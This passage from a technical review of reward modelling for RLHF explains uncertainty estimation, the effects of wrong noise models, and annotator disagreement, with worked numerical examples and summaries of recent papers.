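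A full Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is far too many for a language model. Cercola and colleagues therefore apply the method only to the last layer, which in their small model has about 512 parameters. The earlier layers turn each prompt and response into a list of features z, and the reward is θ·z. With a normal prior of variance 1/λ on each parameter, the Hessian is

H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ,

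where pᵢ is the fitted probability of the choice in comparison i, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a response's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is large when its features point in directions that the compared pairs seldom covered. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.05 when the model is 95% sure, so close contests reveal the most about reward differences.

*RewardUQ* omits this factor because keeping it would require recomputing the whole sum whenever θ changes. In the 10-of-10 example, omitting it would raise the curvature to 11 and cut the spread from 0.65 to 0.30.

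A last-layer posterior also treats the features as certain. If the earlier layers give an unusual response features similar to those of familiar ones, the calculated uncertainty will be low. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) makes both the features and the last-layer weights random, and includes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as a special case. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead fits the reward together with a function for how consistent annotators are in different contexts, then derives confidence bounds from the estimates' large-sample distribution.

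### Ensembles and adapters

An ensemble trains several reward models and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The low-compute version in *RewardUQ* trains 20 small networks on the same frozen features, each from its own random initialization. A penalty keeps each network near its initial weights, so the networks' predictions converge where the labels constrain them and still differ elsewhere. The random initializations thus act as a prior.

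The arbitrary zero level can distort this measure. Suppose one network scores A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11. Both give A a score 1 higher than B's, yet the standard deviation of A's score is about 7. *RewardUQ* adds a second penalty that pulls each network's scores towards zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

Networks that share frozen features cannot differ in how they represent the input. Low-rank adapters let them differ at every layer without copying the whole model. An adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. The *RewardUQ* ensemble has eight such adapters.

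Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the network's parameters to a small set of directions and keep a normal posterior over those. Each new label updates the posterior, which then serves as the prior for the next update. Sampling many reward models this way takes little compute. The experiments covered simulated control tasks but no language models.

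### A reward model that reads examples

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the posterior on the choice probability instead of the network's parameters. Their model reads some example comparisons along with the pair it has to judge. For each response it outputs a utility and a confidence. The difference in utilities sets the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, and the confidences set how concentrated it is. Training rewards the model for favouring the chosen response and penalises it, with weight λ, for moving away from a uniform prior. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the Hessian.)

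This is variational inference: the network learns to output an approximate posterior directly. The penalty keeps the answer finite. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single label, the best mean is

(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ).

At λ = 1 this is 2/3, a reward gap of 0.69. At λ = 0.1 it is 11/12, a gap of 2.40. Ordinary Bayesian updating from a uniform prior would give the same result after 10 wins out of 10, so lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 makes one label count as ten.

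The penalty also had a large effect in the experiments. The researchers reversed a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same fraction of its judgements. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.25 without the penalty and 0.10 with it, using a λ that shrank as the number of examples grew. On RM-Bench, a test of reward-model accuracy, the model improved from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model (70.2%). The model's confidence is harder to interpret as evidence, because the best concentration in the theorem is 2 + 1/λ for every pair, which depends on the penalty and not on how relevant the examples are.

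### How good the uncertainty estimates are

*RewardUQ* compares four methods under the same conditions: the ensemble of small networks, the ensemble of adapters, the last-layer Laplace approximation, and dropout, which varies the scores by switching off random parts of a network. The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, then repeated the training on datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000. They started from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from Skywork models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They ran every final test on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models.

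Each method gives an interval around every reward. The study counts a judgement as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Its ranking score rises with confident correct judgements and falls with confident mistakes. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time, and is confident in half of its correct judgements and a fifth of its wrong ones, scores 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1.

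No method was consistently best. The last-layer Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. Model size and starting point mattered most. The Skywork models were more accurate than the general-purpose ones and more confident when correct, especially with the two methods that keep the features frozen. Larger models scored better, but the gains tapered off, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. It is unsurprising that the starting network mattered more than the choice of approximation, since it amounts to a prior learned from earlier data.

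Predicted probabilities were fairly close to observed frequencies. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between the two, was below 0.1 for every method. The corresponding error for the intervals was below 0.01 in those runs and typically below 0.04 across all runs, though it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks at 32 billion parameters. A low interval error is easy to achieve because an error counts only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so an interval from 0% to 100% would have zero error.

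Shen and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations where their model and prior were exactly right. Their 90% intervals for w/τ contained the truth 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But intervals from the prior alone contained the truth about as often and were about as wide, so good coverage did not show that the comparisons had added much information.

### Choosing which pairs to label

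A posterior can also help in choosing which comparison to ask for next. Zhou and Biyik choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Suppose two equally plausible reward functions give A a 90% and a 10% chance of winning. The average prediction is an even split, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, and each function's own prediction has 0.47 bits, so the expected gain from a label is 0.53 bits. If both functions predict an even split, the label is just as unpredictable but provides no information, because neither answer would favour one function over the other.

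The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model, updating the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 labels. They used an ensemble of reward heads to track uncertainty and help choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. By extrapolation, the researchers expect the advantage to reach a factor of 1,000 at a million labels.

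Better questions explain only part of the tenfold saving. The offline baseline collected all its comparisons on responses from the original model, while the new method kept sampling from the model as it improved. The new method also added a small positive constant to the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing partway through training. Cercola and colleagues better isolate the effect of choosing questions, though on a much smaller scale. With 1,400 labels and a 70-million-parameter model, their best setting reached 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for randomly chosen pairs.

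Neither experiment used human labellers. The DeepMind study scored each pair with a larger reward model trained on human feedback, then used those scores in a Bradley-Terry formula with τ = 1 to sample the preferred option. The learner assumed the same formula, so its noise model was correct by construction.

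## What a fitted reward means when the noise model is wrong

People who label real data never follow a noise model exactly, and collecting more labels does not remove the mismatch. As a dataset grows, maximum likelihood settles on the reward function whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to people's actual ones. The two match exactly only if the assumed family of models contains the true one. A Bayesian posterior gathers around the same reward function, so it can become very narrow while its centre stays wrong.

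### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what this compromise is. They start from the records, without assuming that anyone has a reward in mind. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record holds prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. The conditional preference distribution is

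ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

If 100 records pair A with B and people chose A in 71 of them, ω is 0.71.

A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce these shares if and only if each response has a positive strength h such that the odds of y over y′ equal h(x, y) / h(x, y′). The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, as in Luce's product rule. Occasional random answers are enough to break this rule. If people in the toy example, where A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, answer at random 10% of the time, they choose A over B 70.8% of the time (odds of 2.42 to 1), and B over C equally often. The product of those odds is 5.88, but the actual odds of A over C are 5.36, so no set of rewards fits all three pairs.

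The condition holds if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, one good and one bad. The reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is than the bad one to produce the response. Developers who pair a strong model's answers with a weak model's answers meet this condition by design. But if the strong model gives some answer 60% of the time and the weak one gives it 20% of the time, that answer's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, regardless of how good the answer is. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition can fail badly when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then far from independent.

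Their main theorem rewrites the Bradley-Terry training loss as

loss(r) = C + Z × average of KL(ω(y ≻ y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

C and Z do not depend on the reward, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. The proof groups the records by pair. Each pair's contribution to the loss is the sum of a term that measures how divided people are, which does not depend on the reward, and the KL divergence between the distribution of people's choices and the predicted distribution. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to ω in average KL divergence, called the projection of ω onto the Bradley-Terry models.

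In the toy example with random answers, the log-odds are 0.89 for each pair of neighbours and 1.68 for A and C. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted reward gaps are 0.86 between neighbours, which is slightly too small, and 1.72 between A and C, which is slightly too large.

Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the theorem on simulated data with 16 items. They altered the choice probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them, but kept the closest Bradley-Terry reward the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical distance between the fitted reward and that closest reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell much less, from 10.2 percentage points to 6.6. On data that followed a Bradley-Terry model, this error fell from 6.9 points to 2.8.

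### The reward depends on which pairs people compare

The projection weights pairs by frequency, so the same people's preferences can produce different fitted rewards when the mix of pairs changes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that whenever the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, some change in how often the language model produces each response will change the fitted reward differences. It also proves that if both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution, the fitted reward correctly predicts each response's average win rate against that distribution.

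This can reverse a ranking. Suppose people choose X over Y 55% of the time, X over Z 55% of the time and Y over Z 90% of the time. X wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the others, but if the language model produces the three responses equally often, Y's average win rate is 67.5% and X's is 55%, so the fit must rank Y first. It predicts that people will choose Y over X 59% of the time, when they do so 45% of the time.

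Now suppose the language model improves and gives Z only one time in 17, with X and Y equally common, while people's preferences stay the same. Comparisons of X with Y then make up 80% of the informative data, and the fit puts X above Y by 0.11.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) attributes a similar reversal to people's limited attention. In its example, a reward fitted to three equally sampled pairs ranks one response first, although another is best on reflection. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) derives the same kind of weighted projection for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

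Developers who alternate between collecting labels and training face this problem in every round, because each round changes which responses the model produces. Munos and colleagues conclude that the reward model must be completely relearned each time. They prefer a network that takes both responses as input and predicts the choice directly. With unlimited data, its predictions would not depend on how often each pair appeared, but it does not give each response a single score.

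The choice of comparisons also matters on real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% when training on HH-RLHF to 82.2% when training on UltraFeedback itself. They attribute part of the difference to how well the training comparisons cover the distinctions that matter in the test. The datasets also differ in subject and labelling, so the result does not isolate the effect of a wrong noise model.

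### Ignoring random answers

Using the wrong noise model distorts the sizes of fitted rewards. This is easiest to see with two responses per prompt, where the Bradley-Terry model can match every choice share exactly. Suppose people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and a developer fits the plain logistic model. A true reward gap of 1 gives a win rate of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.731 = 70.8%, so the fitted gap is the log-odds of 70.8%, or 0.89. A true gap of 4 gives a win rate of 93.4% and a fitted gap of 2.65.

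| True reward gap | Win rate | Recovered gap | Share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 89% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 | 84% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 2.65 | 66% |
| 8 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 37% |

Rescaling the rewards cannot fix this. If the developer stretches them until the smallest gap is right, the true gap of 4 is still estimated as 2.99. The opposite mistake, assuming that 10% of answers are random when none are, inflates large gaps. A true gap of 2 is then estimated as 2.49.

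Every recovered gap in the table has the right sign, so the fitted reward ranks the responses in the correct order. With more than two responses, the order is still correct if they all face the same mix of opponents. A better response wins more often against each opponent, so it has a higher average win rate over that mix, and the fit preserves average win rates.

The fit can still rank responses in the wrong order if people compare some pairs directly and others only through intermediate responses. Suppose P is 4.5 better than a weak response W, and people compare the two directly. Suppose Q is only 4 better than W, and people compare them only through a chain of three intermediate responses, with a gap of 1 at each step. The fit puts P 2.75 above W and Q 3.54 above W, so it wrongly ranks Q above P, because four small gaps shrink less in total than one large gap.

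### A wrong link function in simulated robots

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, tested how a wrong link function affects training. They trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, on comparisons of their movements. A program labelled the comparisons using either the logistic link or a linear one, in which the choice probability rises at a constant rate with the reward gap until it reaches 100%.

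Two of their methods, ZPG and Sign-SZPO, are nearly alike. Both nudge the robot's controller in a random direction and collect preferences about which version did better. ZPG inverts the logistic curve to estimate the reward difference and scales its step by that estimate. Sign-SZPO uses only the direction of the preference, so it needs no link function. The next table compares the average true reward at the end of training for these and two other methods.

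| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic labeller | HalfCheetah, linear labeller | Hopper, logistic labeller | Hopper, linear labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG (assumes logistic) | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO (assumes no link) | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy (assumes no link) | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning (assumes logistic) | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

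When the labeller switched from logistic to linear, ZPG's performance fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by 3% and 2%. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still moved in the right direction but took steps of the wrong size. ZPG remained far better than the weaker methods.

The wrong link may not account for the whole loss, because changing the labeller's link also changes how noisy the answers are. The evolution strategy uses no link function and just keeps whichever variant the labeller prefers, yet it still lost 22% on Hopper. The method in the last row is the closest to RLHF, but it did so badly with both labellers that we can learn little about the mismatch from its results.

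### Biased people and Boltzmann models

A person's choices can also depart from a noise model systematically. Robotics researchers studied this by inferring rewards from human behavior, usually assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases acting in small artificial worlds. They computed the exact posterior over a finite set of possible rewards and checked how much probability it gave to the true one. When they assumed that a systematically biased person made Boltzmann choices, the posterior could be worse than the prior, in which case the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour.

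In one example, a person in a grid can walk to a small reward nearby or a larger one further off. The person plans only a few steps ahead, so they don't take the larger reward into account and walk to the small one. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one, so a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller. More observations of the same behaviour would make the robot more confident in this wrong conclusion.

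Inference that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than inference under the Boltzmann assumption. Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour does. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved in two distinct ways, which gave the robot about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

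These results leave open how wrong a model has to be before it does harm. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result covers actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model in every situation, and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the squared error between this person's true reward and the inferred one exceeds half the largest value possible.

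Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's construction changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In their example, there is one recorded action, and the person is a billion times likelier to act within a narrow interval around it than the assumed model predicts, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. If the interval is far narrower than a billionth of the range, the person's actual behaviour almost matches the assumed model. But because the recorded action falls inside the interval, it is overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, which the assumed model gives no special reason to infer. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, since someone has to choose the bias after seeing the data.

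Their encouraging theorem rules out such cases by requiring the log-probability of every action to be a smoothly curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters θ, with curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour).

The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so halving the bound on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

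The constant c matters as much as the divergence. For a Bradley-Terry choice, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted win rate. The curvature is 0.20 at a reward gap of 1 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, so a guarantee that covers gaps up to 4 is eleven times weaker than one that covers gaps only up to 1. The theorem does not cover a person who answers at random 10% of the time, because under that person's true noise model the log-probability of a surprising label becomes convex beyond a gap of about 1.5. Past that point, the label's pull weakens as the gap grows.

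Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also bound the divergence for short-sighted people. The bound grows with the difference between the true and assumed discount factors, which set how much later rewards count, but it can be extremely loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it allows a divergence of 900, so it does not rule out the failures that Chan and colleagues found.

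The experiments were more reassuring than the bounds. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, smaller divergences went with smaller reward errors for every bias the researchers simulated. They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity, and trained a model to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. But each task had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, and a reward model for language can be wrong in far more ways.

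### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that errors in the size of the reward often do no harm. A reward model is used to find good responses, so it only has to rank them correctly. Applying an increasing function to the true reward changes the predicted choice probabilities but not which response is best. They call this argument order consistency and keep it in the conference version of the paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025).

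If labellers are right at least half the time, and more often when the reward gap is larger, then a model that agrees with more than 85% of the labels is guaranteed to mostly agree with the true order too. This assumption covers the logistic and probit models and the model with random answers, but not the short-sighted person, who reliably picks the worse option. The guarantee does not apply to OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT, which matched about 72% of the labels.

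If only the order of the responses matters, a developer can drop the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without the opposing response as input, and use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. In the toy example, if each response meets the other two equally often, A wins 81% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 19%. The classifier's rewards are then 1.42, 0 and −1.42.

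With unlimited data and opponents drawn from the same distribution, the classifier orders responses the same way as the Bradley-Terry fit, because both rank them by average win rate. It would therefore also rank Y above X in the earlier example. Any advantage must come from how the methods behave on limited, noisy data.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 experimental runs, using six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the true scores and the simulated labels. Each new reward model then picked the best of 500 responses, and the team measured how much the true score improved. The classifiers generally did better, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from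 5% to 38%.

Human data are probably on the noisier side. If OpenAI's contractors made mistakes independently, their 72.6% agreement would imply that at least 16% of their labels were wrong. However, the simulated labellers followed a logistic curve, so Bradley-Terry's noise model was correct in every run. The experiments show that a method can do well without modelling the noise, but they do not test either method under a wrong link function.

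Best-of-n is the ideal case for the order argument because its choice depends only on which response has the highest score. Replacing every score with its square root or logarithm, where these exist, leaves the choice the same, and so does shrinking the gap between two responses from 4 to 2.65.

The argument fails when training or evaluation averages rewards. Suppose the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 4, 1 and 0, and people compare A and B only with C. If the developer ignores the 10% of answers that are random, the fitted rewards are 2.65, 0.89 and 0, which are in the right order. Suppose also that one language model always gives B, and another gives A 30% of the time and C the rest. Their true average rewards are 1 and 1.2, so the second model is better. Their fitted averages are 0.89 and 0.79, so the developer picks the first. Penalised training makes a similar trade-off when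 it weighs average reward against the KL penalty.

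## Disagreement between annotators treated as noise

If 70 of 100 people choose A over B, everyone might slightly prefer A but waver, each picking it about 70% of the time if asked repeatedly. Alternatively, 70 people might always pick A while 30 always pick B. The Bradley-Terry model infers a reward gap of 0.85 in both cases, because its likelihood depends only on how many labels favour each response.

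Asking each person twice would distinguish the wavering population from the divided one. A person's two answers always match in the divided population, but they match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in the wavering one, provided the first answer doesn't influence the second. Comparing answers from two different people doesn't help, because those match 58% of the time in both populations. Reward-model training pools labels without tracking who gave them, so it treats both kinds of disagreement as noise.

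### How often people agree

Early RLHF projects reported agreement on roughly 63% to 77% of comparisons, including 72.6% among OpenAI's contractors. Recent figures are similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts.

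The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but a model can exceed that figure by predicting the majority choice. If 70% of people prefer A, two people agree 58% of the time, while a model that predicts A matches 70% of them. With an agreement rate of 71.4%, the maximum accuracy for predicting one expert's choice could be anywhere from 71% to 83%. It is lowest if disagreement occurs only on evenly split pairs and highest if disagreement is spread equally over all pairs.

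*TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data automatically, reports agreement of nearly 80% among human annotators on a sample of 300 prompts, and more than 90% among language models that labelled the same sample. Developers who replace people with language models therefore get more consistent labels but lose some of the real differences between people.

Few studies ask the same person to judge the same comparison twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which collected preferences about how assistants use what they remember of a user, retested ten participants after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% of those where the first preference had been slight. The sample is small, and a change to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, but people evidently change their answers fairly often when their preference is slight.

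Annotators also differ from one another. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual items, yet their labels ranked the dataset's six language models identically. Each group gave only two labels per item, so some of that disagreement must come from individual annotators wavering. Matching model rankings can still hide a lot of disagreement about particular responses, which a reward model has to score.

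### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions the annotator followed. Random error also counts, so Thurstone's model is a special case.

*Distributional Preference Learning* describes an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

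Siththaranjan and colleagues call a response's average win rate its Borda count, after an 18th-century voting rule. As the result from Munos and colleagues implies, the fitted reward ranks responses by this average when both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. They assume unlimited data and a separate score for each response. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the slope with respect to each response's reward is zero, which requires

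average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of P(y over z) over z.

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward. The proof makes no assumption about why people disagree. The identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo's work in 1929.

If each person always picks the response they value more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. Average utility depends on how much each person gains or loses, but a percentile stays between 0 and 100, so an extreme loss lowers the Borda count little more than a moderate one does. This limit protects the majority from a few people with extreme preferences, and also explains why the Pell Grant loses.

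The two measures rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. Otherwise the rankings can differ, even if a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

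Borda counts also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, X, Z. X wins 80% of the time on average against the other two responses and Y wins 70%, so X gets the highest reward. If the 40% pretend to like X least, X's average falls to 60% while Y's stays at 70%, and Y gets the highest reward instead.

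Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on HH-RLHF, where people chose the more helpful response for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. The context is hidden because the labels do not show a reward model trained on both halves which instruction applied. They then tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

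Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined. The method therefore detected a missing factor without having data on it. It cannot show whether that factor is disagreement between people or inconsistency in each person's judgments, because both widen the range.

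A second version, which gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of scores, reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4% when the researchers judged each response by the bottom 1% of that distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

### Mild preferences against strong ones

Suppose 70% of people value A one unit above B, and 30% value it ten units below B. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with τ = 1. People in the first group choose A 73.1% of the time, and people in the second almost never do, so the pooled share for A is

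0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 = 51.2%.

The fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.05, but the average utility difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so A is much worse on average.

The strength of the minority's preference barely affects the result. If they valued A five units below B instead of ten, the pooled share choosing A would be 51.4%. If they valued it a million units below, the share would still be 51.2%, because at ten units they already almost never choose A. More consistent choices would make the error larger. If every annotator always chose the option they valued more, A would win 70% of comparisons and the fitted gap would rise to 0.85.

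A population in which everyone values A 0.05 above B would produce the same pooled data. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two populations. A person's two answers would match about 50% of the time in the uniform population, and 72% of the time in the divided one, where the minority always gives the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of voter in a population. The money judgements that Whitfill and Slocum collected would address the problem more directly because they measure how much each person cares.

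### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility a training method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 4 means people may get only a quarter of the utility they could have had.

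The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same noise scale τ. The two responses in each pair are drawn independently from one data distribution, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. There is a single prompt, and every response can have its own reward. The trained model and the ideal model must both stay within the same KL divergence of the reference model.

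Their bounds depend on 1/τ, the log-odds that a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0. The table gives the bounds when 1/τ is large. Nash learning, the method from Munos and colleagues, looks for a model whose responses would not lose on average to those of any other permitted model.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least 1/(2τ) | at least 1/(2τ) |
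| Nash learning | 1/(2τ) | 1/(2τ) |
| RLHF | at least 1/τ, at most of order 1/τ² | can grow exponentially with 1/τ |

The 70/30 example comes close to the bound in the first row. Dividing its utilities by ten gives A an average of 0.07 and B an average of 0.30, with τ = 0.1. RLHF without a KL limit always answers A, so its distortion on this example is 4.3, and the bound is 5.0. Nash learning also answers A, because 51% of choices favour it.

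The first row holds because in some populations every comparison is a coin flip. With τ = 0.1, suppose 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, although the special response has five times the average utility of any other. If there are many responses, no method can do much better than guess which one is special.

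The exponential result for RLHF needs a more elaborate example. With τ still at 0.1, suppose one person in 5,000 values response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but the few people who favor b raise its win rate against c to 0.0245%, compared with 0.0223% for a. If c appears 30,000 times as often as a or b in the data, comparisons with c dominate the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. Yet a wins 73% of direct comparisons with b, and its average utility is 500 times as high.

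This would not matter if the model could answer c. But suppose the reference model answers a half the time, b half the time, and c with only vanishing probability. The KL limit then prevents RLHF from making c likely, and RLHF can move nearly all the probability to b. Gölz and colleagues point out that this case depends on a large difference between the data distribution and the reference model. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two are the same.

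Oko, Ulichney and colleagues take up that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply keeps the individual Bradley-Terry model but studies RLHF with clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before the language model is trained. Its main positive result is that distortion is at most a constant times 1/τ, which is the best possible rate up to the constant. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), this result holds when both responses in each pair come from the reference model, comparisons are unlimited, and 1/τ is at least 1.

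When the two distributions differ, Oko and colleagues find that distortion in a representative regime grows roughly as B/τ, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between any response's probabilities in the two distributions. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one distribution as in the other, B is about 3. In the example with c, B is very large because c is abundant in the data and nearly absent from the reference model.

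The two papers' theorems are compatible, and the practical question is how closely the compared responses match the reference model's own. Developers can get a close match by collecting comparisons on responses from the reference model. A team that reuses a public reward model, as the *Rufus-Air* team did, can't assume one. Even a perfect match does not remove the loss in the 70/30 example, where only two responses exist and the fit reproduces their choice shares exactly.

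Losses on real ratings may be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured average utility from held-out people's ratings. They calculated distortion for six overlapping groups, such as people with children, by comparing each group's result with the best single distribution of coffees for that group. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. A method that was given people's groups and could serve them differently reduced this to 1.08. Serving the four coffees equally often gave 1.12, so the worst-off group did worse with training on pooled preferences than with no training. The study did not test RLHF, and choosing among four coffees leaves less room for a disastrous answer than an open-ended prompt does.

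### Several rewards in place of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with a weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, for example, those functions should have 70% of the weight. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between that weight and the share of people, averaged over pairs from the reference model, is at most ε.

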